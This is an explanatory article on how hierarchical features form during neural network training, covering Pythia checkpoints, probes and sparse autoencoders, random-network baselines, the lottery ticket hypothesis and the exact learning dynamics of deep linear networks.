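# How hierarchical representations form during neural network training, and why their formation is hard to track

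## Layers, features and checkpoints: what there is to track

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from below. This arithmetic depends on other numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs are good. By the end, the later layers respond to complicated patterns, such as a dog's face or a repeated phrase, which they compute from simpler patterns detected by earlier layers. Researchers call this arrangement a hierarchical representation.

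Nobody designs the hierarchy of representations in a neural network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Most research on the internal workings of neural networks examines them after training has finished. A smaller branch, developmental interpretability, examines how those workings form. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying a finished network to anatomy and studying its formation to embryology.

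### Layers, activations and features

A typical layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights and applies a fixed rule to each result. One common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting vector is the layer's activation for that input. A representation is the way the layer's activations encode inputs, taken over many inputs. For example, finding out how the layer separates dogs from cats requires its activations for a large collection of photographs.

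Most language models use a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network keeps a vector for each token. Every layer adds two updates to that vector. The first comes from an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the second comes from a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and all later layers take it as input.

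A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "there is a vertical edge here" or "the previous word was *Captain*". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a similar term for each other feature present. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. They also list cases where a straight direction describes the encoding badly, so treating features as directions is a working approximation.

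The direction matters because the individual coordinates of an activation may mean nothing. Elhage and colleagues argue that applying an invertible transformation to all of a network's word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that come next, changes the coordinates but leaves the outputs the same. The same is true of the residual stream. Inside an MLP, by contrast, a function like ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so individual coordinates (neurons) are more likely to line up with features.

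### A hierarchy in images and one in text

The classic pictures of a hierarchy come from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained an eight-layer network to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories, then traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Layer 4 responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs in many poses.

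Each layer in this network receives only the output of the layer directly below, so a dog-face feature in layer 4 must be a function of the activations in layer 3. The pictures do not show which function. Finding it requires tracing a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

For text, suppose a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and, a page later, "Captain" again. The simplest useful feature, a previous-token feature, is active on "Okafor" because the token before it was "Captain". An induction feature is active on the later "Captain" and helps the model predict "Okafor". More generally, induction features help predict [B] after the second [A] in the pattern [A][B] … [A]. This prediction builds on the previous-token feature, since the network needs some record, at the position of "Okafor", that "Captain" came just before. Context-sensitive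 features are more complex and depend on the wider passage. For example, one might be active on "Captain" only where the text is about cricket.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found all three kinds in one language model, which appeared broadly in that order during training. All of them came from a single layer, so this is an order in time, whereas the pictures from Zeiler and Fergus show an order in depth. Showing that the two go together, with simple features both in lower layers and earlier in training, needs separate evidence.

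### Why every layer moves at once

Training begins with random initialisation, in which the software fills the weights with small random numbers. If every weight started equal, the units in a layer would all compute the same thing and receive the same corrections, so they would never become different.

In each training step, a batch of examples passes up through the layers and produces outputs. The software computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong those outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Backpropagation calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It starts from the error at the output and carries it down the stack one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's weights. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

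The consequence appears even in a network with two layers and one weight in each. Its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. Suppose the input x and the correct answer are both 1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.1. The output is 0.05, an error of −0.95. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for the upper weight w₂ is the error times w₁, or −0.475, and its slope for the lower weight w₁ is the error times w₂, or −0.095. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes w₂ to 0.1475 and w₁ to 0.5095.

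At the next step the slope for w₁ is about −0.136, more than 40% steeper than before. It is steeper because the weight above w₁ changed, while the input and the correct answer stayed the same and w₁ hardly moved.

The same is true of networks with billions of weights. A lower layer's correction depends on the current weights of the layers above it, while the activations from lower layers affect how an upper layer is corrected. Every layer changes at every step, so fully understanding one layer's history requires knowing the others'.

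### Checkpoints and the Pythia suite

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one training step. Researchers can run the same inputs through a series of checkpoints and compare the activations. Zeiler and Fergus did something close to this when they redrew a random selection of features at eight points between the first and 64th passes through the training images. Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, such as the order of the data. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment.

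For language models, the standard material is Pythia, a set of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this purpose at the research group EleutherAI. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The smallest has 6 layers and uses 512 numbers per token, and the largest has 36 layers and uses 5,120. Each size exists in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of it without near-duplicates. Within each version, every model received the same text in the same order, and anyone can look up what a model had been trained on by a given step.

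Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints:

| Training steps | Spacing | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random initialisation, before any update | 1 |
| 1 to 512 | powers of two (1, 2, 4, … 512) | 10 |
| 1,000 to 143,000 | every 1,000 steps | 143 |

One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run about 300 billion. Checkpoints are frequent at the start, but there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, when the model trains on roughly a billion tokens.

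Few studies use all 154 checkpoints. The suite now includes a smaller model with 14 million weights, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention handles ambiguous words, used every checkpoint of that model but only 20 for each larger one. Ge and colleagues used 32. In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues used seven, with none between step 0 and step 1,000, although they found that features appeared and disappeared fastest in that interval.

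### Reading an activation

A probe is the simplest tool for finding out what an activation contains. Researchers train this small classifier to predict a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's activations. If a simple probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

A probe's success can mislead in two ways. The probe may have memorised a label for each word, so careful researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the first probe's. The network may also never use the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the information is unused, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

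Probes also require researchers to choose the property in advance. Features nobody has named are hard to find because many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and the features interfere with each other.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm when two features are rarely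 present together. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

Researchers try to undo the sharing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its loss combines the error in rebuilding the activation with a penalty for using many directions at once, though some versions impose a fixed limit instead. For the 768-number activations of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues used a dictionary of 49,152 directions, 64 times the size of the activation, and allowed 32 to be active at a time. Many of the directions can be read as features. But a readable direction may play no causal part in the original network's computation, and Barez and colleagues warn that many such features may be illusory.

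A probe or sparse autoencoder trained at one checkpoint works less well at another because the feature directions have moved. Researchers can train a new one at each checkpoint and match the results afterwards, or train a crosscoder, which shares one set of features across several checkpoints.

### Three separate questions

Three questions about a layer are easy to confuse: when it stops changing, what it encodes at a given step, and how it came to encode that.

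Researchers can measure when a layer stops changing without knowing what it represents. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) compared each layer's activations at successive checkpoints with those at the last one, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). A high score early in training means the layer already arranges inputs much as it will at the end, but the score doesn't show whether that arrangement is useful or trivial.

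What a layer encodes and how it encodes it can also settle at different times. Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models. By step 1,000, most of these features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still nearly unrelated to their final ones. The researchers had picked features whose responses stayed steady, which explains part of the early settling but not the later movement of the directions.

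A probe's score over time is poor evidence of how a layer came to encode something. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 linguistic properties at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They then measured how far the gradient of the loss concentrated on the directions each probe used, compared with random directions and with a probe for random labels. The first clear peak in this concentration came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 properties in the 410-million-weight model, and for 9 in the one-billion-weight model. For several properties, the concentration then fell while the probe's score stayed level, so training has often done most to shape a property at a different step from the one where the property is easiest to read.

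This still shows only timing and alignment. To show that one thing caused another, researchers have to intervene in training itself. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that did this, in which degrading the training data early in a run caused permanent damage, but the same degradation later did not.

Answering all three questions for a real network is difficult for several reasons. A randomly initialized network already has some structure. The layers change together, and the coordinates that describe them shift during training. Much of the progress never shows in the loss, and many of the measures that would reveal it can only be built once the model is finished. There is also no record of what happens between checkpoints.

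## A randomly initialised transformer: why the starting point already looks interpretable

Anyone who wants to follow features as they form needs to know what the network contained before training. The usual tools for finding features find plenty of them in an untrained language model, even though its weights are random and its predictions are worthless. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran these tools on trained and random versions of Pythia, and the interpretability scores were hardly different in the largest model they tried.

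### Trained and random versions of one model

The experiment compared five versions of Pythia at each of five sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

| Version | Embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
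| Step 0 | Pythia's original random ones | Pythia's original random ones |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | new random numbers | new random numbers |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | trained | new random numbers |
| Control | a new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

The new random numbers have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. The match matters because training changes the scale of the weights, so a step-0 model differs from a trained one in scale as well as content.

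In the control, a word like "papers" enters the network as a different vector each time it occurs, so the input has no consistent information about which word it is. The other four versions use the same vector for every occurrence of a word, even if that vector is random.

Heap and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each version, at every layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

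### How a language model explains and scores a feature

The dictionary for one layer of the 6.9-billion-weight model has about 262,000 directions, far too many to interpret by hand. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 from each dictionary and used another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to interpret them:

1. They ran a large body of text through the Pythia model and collected passages where the direction was most active.
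2. Llama read these passages and wrote a short explanation, for example that the direction responds to the word "black" when it describes something.
3. They marked tokens in a mix of passages, some where the direction really was active and some where it wasn't. Llama read the explanation and had to pick out the correct markings.

The score measures how well a description predicts when a direction is active. It is the probability that Llama rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A direction can score highly even if the property described is trivial and the network doesn't use it.

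In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlap across the layers, while the control stays near 0.5. The scores distinguish trained models from random ones better when the models are small. The random versions of the 70-million-weight model scored relatively low, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear gap between trained and random models.

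The trained and random versions separate on a different measure, token entropy, which describes how widely a direction's activity spreads over different tokens. If p is the share of the activity that falls on a given token, the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens. It is zero for a direction that responds to one token only. Heap and colleagues print 16 randomly sampled features for each version of the largest model, two per layer examined, and these average out as follows:

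| Version | Explanation score | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

These are small samples, but the full results follow the same pattern. In the trained model, features spread over more tokens in higher layers, while in the random models they stay tied to one or a few tokens in every layer.

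One step-0 direction in layer 8 scored 0.94 with the explanation that it marks the dollar sign as a unit of currency, but it was also active on the dollar sign in the name of the rapper A$AP Rocky. Another, in layer 28, scored 0.97 as a marker of age, but it was active on "old" in both "44-year-old" and the surname Bartholdy. Both directions respond to a token, and the meaning came from Llama's explanations. By contrast, a layer-20 direction in the trained model scored 0.90 for responding to the beginnings of surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, which do not share a token.

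### Why an untrained network yields readable features

Part of the explanation is the text itself. Each position holds exactly one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so any given token is rare, and tokens tend to mean something to a human reader. Board games differ because a useful concept, such as a fork in chess, need not be rare. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one reason earlier researchers who worked on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

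Random layers preserve most of this structure. Let z be a list with one entry per vocabulary token, where nearly all entries are zero, and let D be the table of token directions. The activation is Dz. A layer that multiplies it by random weights W produces WDz, which has the same sparse list z but a new table of directions, WD. A sparse autoencoder can recover the new directions as well as it could the old ones.

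Suppose a language has only three tokens, "cat", "sat" and "mat", and the network represents each with two numbers. The embeddings and the layer's weights are random. The first row of weights is (0.5, −1.2) and the second is (0.8, 0.4). The embedding of "cat" is (1.0, 0.2), so the layer's first output for it is 0.5 × 1.0 − 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.26.

| Token | Random embedding | After the random layer | Angle |
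|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.26, 0.88) | 74° |
| sat | (−0.6, 0.9) | (−1.38, −0.12) | 185° |
| mat | (−0.3, −1.1) | (1.17, −0.68) | 330° |

The three tokens still point in three clearly different directions. A sparse autoencoder that can use one direction at a time will rebuild every activation perfectly if it learns these three. Llama would then label the first direction "the word cat", because "cat" appears in every passage where that direction is active, and the label would get a near-perfect score even though the network has learned nothing.

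Real activations also contain traces of neighbouring tokens, but moderate mixing does little harm. Adding a fifth of the "sat" vector to the "cat" vector gives (−0.02, 0.86). Its overlap with the "cat" direction is 0.82 and its overlaps with the other two are negative, so the right direction still responds. In the control, "cat" would have a new vector each time, so there would be no "cat" direction to find.

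This argument still holds for real layers with a ReLU, even though a ReLU would turn both numbers for "sat" into zeros. Real layers have thousands of units, and with random weights roughly half will be positive for any given token. The residual stream also carries the original vector past each layer.

Random layers may even make activations look sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues built artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Sparse autoencoders needed far fewer active directions to describe this data than random noise. The difference was much smaller after both passed through a random two-layer network, which suggests that such a network makes its outputs sparse whatever the input. It is not yet known whether this effect matters more in transformers than the preservation of sparsity already in the input.

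An interpretable feature at step 0 is therefore not evidence of learning, and neither is one at step 10,000 if an untrained network yields the same kind of feature. Every measurement needs an untrained baseline, including similarity scores such as CKA and the features that crosscoders find at step 0.

The step-0 model may not be a sufficient baseline on its own. On several measures, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. Researchers who compare late checkpoints only with step 0 could therefore mistake a change in weight scale for a change in what the network encodes.

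Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder on a trained model by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much the loss rises. This check is uninformative at the start of training, because a randomly initialised model's loss is high with or without the replacement.

### Does abstractness solve the problem?

Heap and colleagues recommend using random baselines and measuring how abstract features are. They offer token entropy as a preliminary measure. Token entropy isn't enough on its own, because the control's meaningless directions spread over as many tokens as those in the upper layers of the trained model. High entropy together with a good explanation is a better sign of abstraction. In the random models, directions that spread over more tokens tended to have worse explanations, while some in the trained model spread widely and still had good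 explanations.

That combination helps to tell a trained network from an untrained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the combination also shows that the sparse autoencoder has found the network's own features. Its experiments used trained language models and made the sparse autoencoders partly random instead.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder determines which directions are active for a given input, and the decoder is the table of directions itself. Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped versions:

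- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each direction responds to, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. One test asked how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder could rebuild. Another tried to predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant direction, where guessing scores 0.5. A third edited the model's knowledge, for instance to make it place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The results for one common type of autoencoder,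 with about 160 directions active at a time, were:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations and tested them. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on average, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of directions scored above 0.7.

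Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, which somewhat overstates the result because no single baseline does so on every test. In 30 comparisons covering three layers in two language models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, 21 on concept prediction and 20 on editing.

The soft-frozen version also leaves directions considerable room to change. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can still align much more closely with a real feature than a random one would, though it can't line up with it fully.

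Even so, the result is a problem for abstractness as a test. Some directions in the handicapped dictionaries responded to expressions about future events and deadlines, or to words for kindness and other good traits. These would probably pass a test that required both high token entropy and a good explanation. The likely reason is that the underlying language model was trained, so its activations already group related contexts, and a partly random direction can pick up some of that grouping. Abstract features are therefore decent evidence that a network has learned something by a given checkpoint, but much weaker evidence about which directions the network uses.

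Korznikov and colleagues found a further problem using artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, which Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. A feature that seems to emerge at a certain checkpoint may therefore have existed earlier and only then become common enough for the dictionary to include.

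### What the initial weights decide

The readable features at step 0 come mostly from the text. The random weights could still matter in another way, by containing lucky combinations that shape what training builds. The best-known work on this is Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting weights, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket and looked for it like this:

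1. Start a network from random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the connections whose trained weights are closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values and train again.

They usually repeated the cycle many times, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. On handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the original 266,000 weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and a ticket with only 3.6% of the weights did as well as the full network. On small colour photographs, tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

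A control network kept the winning ticket's connections but gave them new random weights. On the digits, at 21% of the original size, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times faster than this control and was half a percentage point more accurate. So its advantage depended on the starting values as well as the connections.

Frankle and Carbin found that the winning weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which suggests that they were not nearly trained at the start. The full network has to be trained first to identify which connections to keep, so the choice of connections contains information from the end of training. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training works by finding a lucky subnetwork, but they did not test this.

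The result also depended on network size. In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found tickets only with a lower learning rate or one that rose gradually at the start. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) then tested ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying ImageNet photographs. Its ticket reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a random subnetwork. Tickets worked in such networks only if the researchers reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, about 5.5% of the way through for ResNet-50 and about 0.8% for the smaller ResNet-20.

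Frankle and colleagues explained this with a test of when the outcome of training becomes fixed. They copied a network at some training step, trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. The copies have reached the same low-loss region if the blends work as well as the copies do, and separate regions if the blends work badly.

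Copies made at step 0 ended up in separate regions for all but the smallest network, and the worst blends of their weights did no better than guessing. Copies of ResNet-20 reached the same region if the split came after about 3% of training, and copies of ResNet-50 if it came after about 20%. In these networks, the region a copy reaches depends on the order of the data in the early steps as well as on the initial weights. But the test compares weights, so two copies in separate regions might still have learned similar features.

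The lottery ticket experiments suggest that some random starting points are easier to train from, at least in small image networks. They measured accuracy and speed of learning but did not test for features in the starting weights, so they don't show that a small version of the feature hierarchy exists at step 0.

The initial weights do seem to influence which unit does which job. A ticket's pattern of connections normally fails on a network with different starting weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the numbering of units is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one network may do the job of unit 31 in another. They trained two full networks, paired the units whose activations were most alike, and rearranged the ticket's connections to match. The rearranged pattern worked better than the original, though it too needed weights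 from slightly after step 0. Comparing features across two training runs requires the same kind of matching.

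## Deep linear networks: a case where the whole trajectory can be calculated

The lottery ticket experiments mostly compare the start of training with its end, and checkpoints add only some points in between. Researchers can calculate the whole path for one kind of network, the deep linear network. Its layers have no ReLU or similar function, so each one only multiplies its input by a table of weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses an exact solution for the training of these networks to explain why networks learn broad categories before narrow ones. The same researchers first published the solution in 2013.

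In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare solvable cases like this one to the hydrogen atom in physics. They argue that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of training. Removing the ReLU eliminates much of this complexity, but each layer's corrections still depend on the other layers' weights.

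### The network and its data

The network has one hidden layer and computes y = W₂W₁x. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output y is a list of predicted properties. The hidden activation is W₁x. Multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying by the single matrix W₂W₁, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

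If the learning rate is small, the network sees many examples before its weights change much, so training depends only on averages over the data. Saxe and colleagues also assume white inputs, which means that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. The one average that then matters is the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input goes with each property. Their simplest example has four items and seven properties:

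| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and has a strength s, called its singular value. This table has four modes. One treats all the items alike, one separates animals from plants, one separates the canary from the salmon, and one separates the oak from the rose.

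We can find the strength of the animal-plant mode by giving each animal a weight of ½ and each plant −½, then adding up each row of the table with those weights. "Can move" scores 1, "has roots" scores −1, the bottom four rows score ½ or −½, and the top row scores 0. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which is √3, or about 1.73. The same calculation gives √7 (about 2.65) for the mode that all the items share, and 1 for each of the other two.

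### The equation for one mode

Let c be the strength with which W₁ carries a mode into the hidden layer, and d the strength with which W₂ carries it on to the output. The network's overall strength for that mode is a = c × d, and training should bring a up to s. Gradient descent changes the two parts as follows:

τ dc/dt = d(s − a)

τ dd/dt = c(s − a)

Here t is the number of passes through the data, and τ is a constant that is smaller when the learning rate is higher. These are the same corrections as in the two-weight network described earlier.

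The product a = cd changes at a rate of c times the change in d, plus d times the change in c. That gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). If both layers carry the mode equally strongly, then c² = d² = a, and the equation becomes:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Its solution, starting from a strength of a₀, is:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The growth rate is proportional to both a and the remaining error s − a. The error is largest at the start, but a is tiny, so it barely grows. Growth speeds up as a increases, then slows as a approaches s and the error shrinks towards zero. This produces an S-shaped curve with a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1), so stronger modes rise sooner.

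Without a hidden layer, only one set of weights changes, and the equation for a mode's strength b is τ db/dt = s − b. Learning is fastest at the start and slows steadily. All modes take the same time to approach their final strengths, because s determines the final value of b but not how long b takes to approach it.

Take τ = 1, a starting strength of 0.001, and two modes with strengths 4 and 1. The percentages show how much of its final strength each mode has reached:

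| Time | Hidden layer, s = 4 | Hidden layer, s = 1 | No hidden layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2.0% | 78% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5.2% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 75% | 98% |

With a hidden layer, the strong mode reaches half its final strength at about t = 1.04, when the weak mode is at 0.8% of its final strength. The weak mode reaches half at about t = 3.45. Without a hidden layer, both modes reach half at about t = 0.69.

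Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise. If a₀ is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the weak mode reaches half strength at time 6.9 instead of 3.45, but still takes about 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90%.

The loss mostly reflects the strong mode. Apart from an error that no linear network could remove, each mode contributes ½(s − a)² to the loss, which starts at about 8 for the strong mode and 0.5 for the weak one. By the time the network has learned the strong mode, the loss has fallen by about 94% of the amount it can fall, although the network has learned only one of the two distinctions.

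The solution is exact only under its assumptions, which include equal strengths in both layers and modes that do not mix. Small random weights approximately satisfy these two assumptions, and Saxe and colleagues' simulations from such weights follow the formula well. The formula no longer applies if the network already has substantial knowledge when training starts. It also leaves out the noise from training on random batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the effect of this noise as not yet understood in fully connected deep linear networks when small weights produce plateaus like these.

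### What happens during the plateau

The derivation starts with a network whose directions already match the modes of the data. Random weights point in other directions, so a network that starts with them has to turn towards the modes during training. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) calculated when this happens for white inputs and a special starting point, with small random perpendicular weights in the lower layer and zeros in the upper one.

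Early in training, during the plateau, the directions of the combined matrix W₂W₁ turn to line up with those of the data, while the strengths and the loss stay almost at their starting values. How long this takes hardly depends on how small the starting weights are. The strengths then rise one after another, largest first. With τ = 1, a mode of strength s rises at about time ln(1/ρ)/(2s), where ρ is proportional to the square of the starting weights. This has the same form as the half-strength time above.

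So a network can make progress while its loss is flat, and a measure of direction would detect that progress. It can also learn in separate stages while the loss falls smoothly. Martin and colleagues found that in very large linear networks with a continuous range of mode strengths, the individual steps in the loss merge into one gradual decline, although the network still learns stronger modes before weaker ones.

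### Why broad distinctions come first

In the table of plants and animals, the mode strengths fix the order of learning. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Mode | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45 |

The animal-plant distinction is stronger because it involves all four items and several properties that vary together, while the canary-salmon distinction involves only two items and two properties.

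This order of learning causes temporary mistakes. When the network has learned what animals share but can't yet tell the canary from the salmon, it partly attributes the canary's properties to both. With the values above, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises from about 0 to a peak of about 0.38 at t = 2.6, then falls back to 0. Without a hidden layer, the prediction never rises and falls like this. A researcher who tracked only this property would see the network getting worse during the rise, even though its total error falls throughout training.

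Saxe and colleagues showed that the same order holds for a more general kind of tree. Each property starts at the root with a value of +1 or −1 and passes down to the items at the tips, with a small chance of flipping at every branch. Items that split recently therefore share more properties than items that split earlier. The singular values get smaller at each level down the tree. The time to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branching points there, so if every branch splits into ten, each level takes about three times as long as the one above.

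In earlier simulations of a nonlinear network, the hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear theory gives an explanation for this sequence by reproducing it from a formula.

Broad distinctions are not always learned first, even in data with a tree structure. The squared strength of a distinction equals an item's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to a neighbouring category. If we measure similarity by counting shared properties, the canary's similarity is 3 to itself, 2 to the salmon and 1 to each plant. The squared strength is then (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3 for animals versus plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for canary versus salmon.

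Similarities can be negative if a missing property counts as −1. Suppose the two animals had a similarity of −1 instead of 2, and so did the two plants. The animal-plant distinction would then have a squared strength of 0, and the canary-salmon distinction would have a squared strength of 4. The network would learn the canary-salmon distinction but never the animal-plant one.

A mode also depends on the whole dataset. Saxe and colleagues added one property that the canary and rose shared, such as bright colouring. The fine-grained modes then grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, although the salmon's own properties had not changed.

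The hierarchy here is in the data and the order of learning, not across layers. Both layers learn each mode together, and the network doesn't compute "canary" from a simpler "animal" feature below it. The theory explains why coarse features can appear before fine ones, but it doesn't explain how later layers build on earlier ones, or how higher layers can correct lower ones in some nonlinear networks.

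### One function, many hidden layers

Even in this simple network, the output doesn't determine the hidden layer. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. Elhage and colleagues described the same freedom for the residual stream of a transformer.

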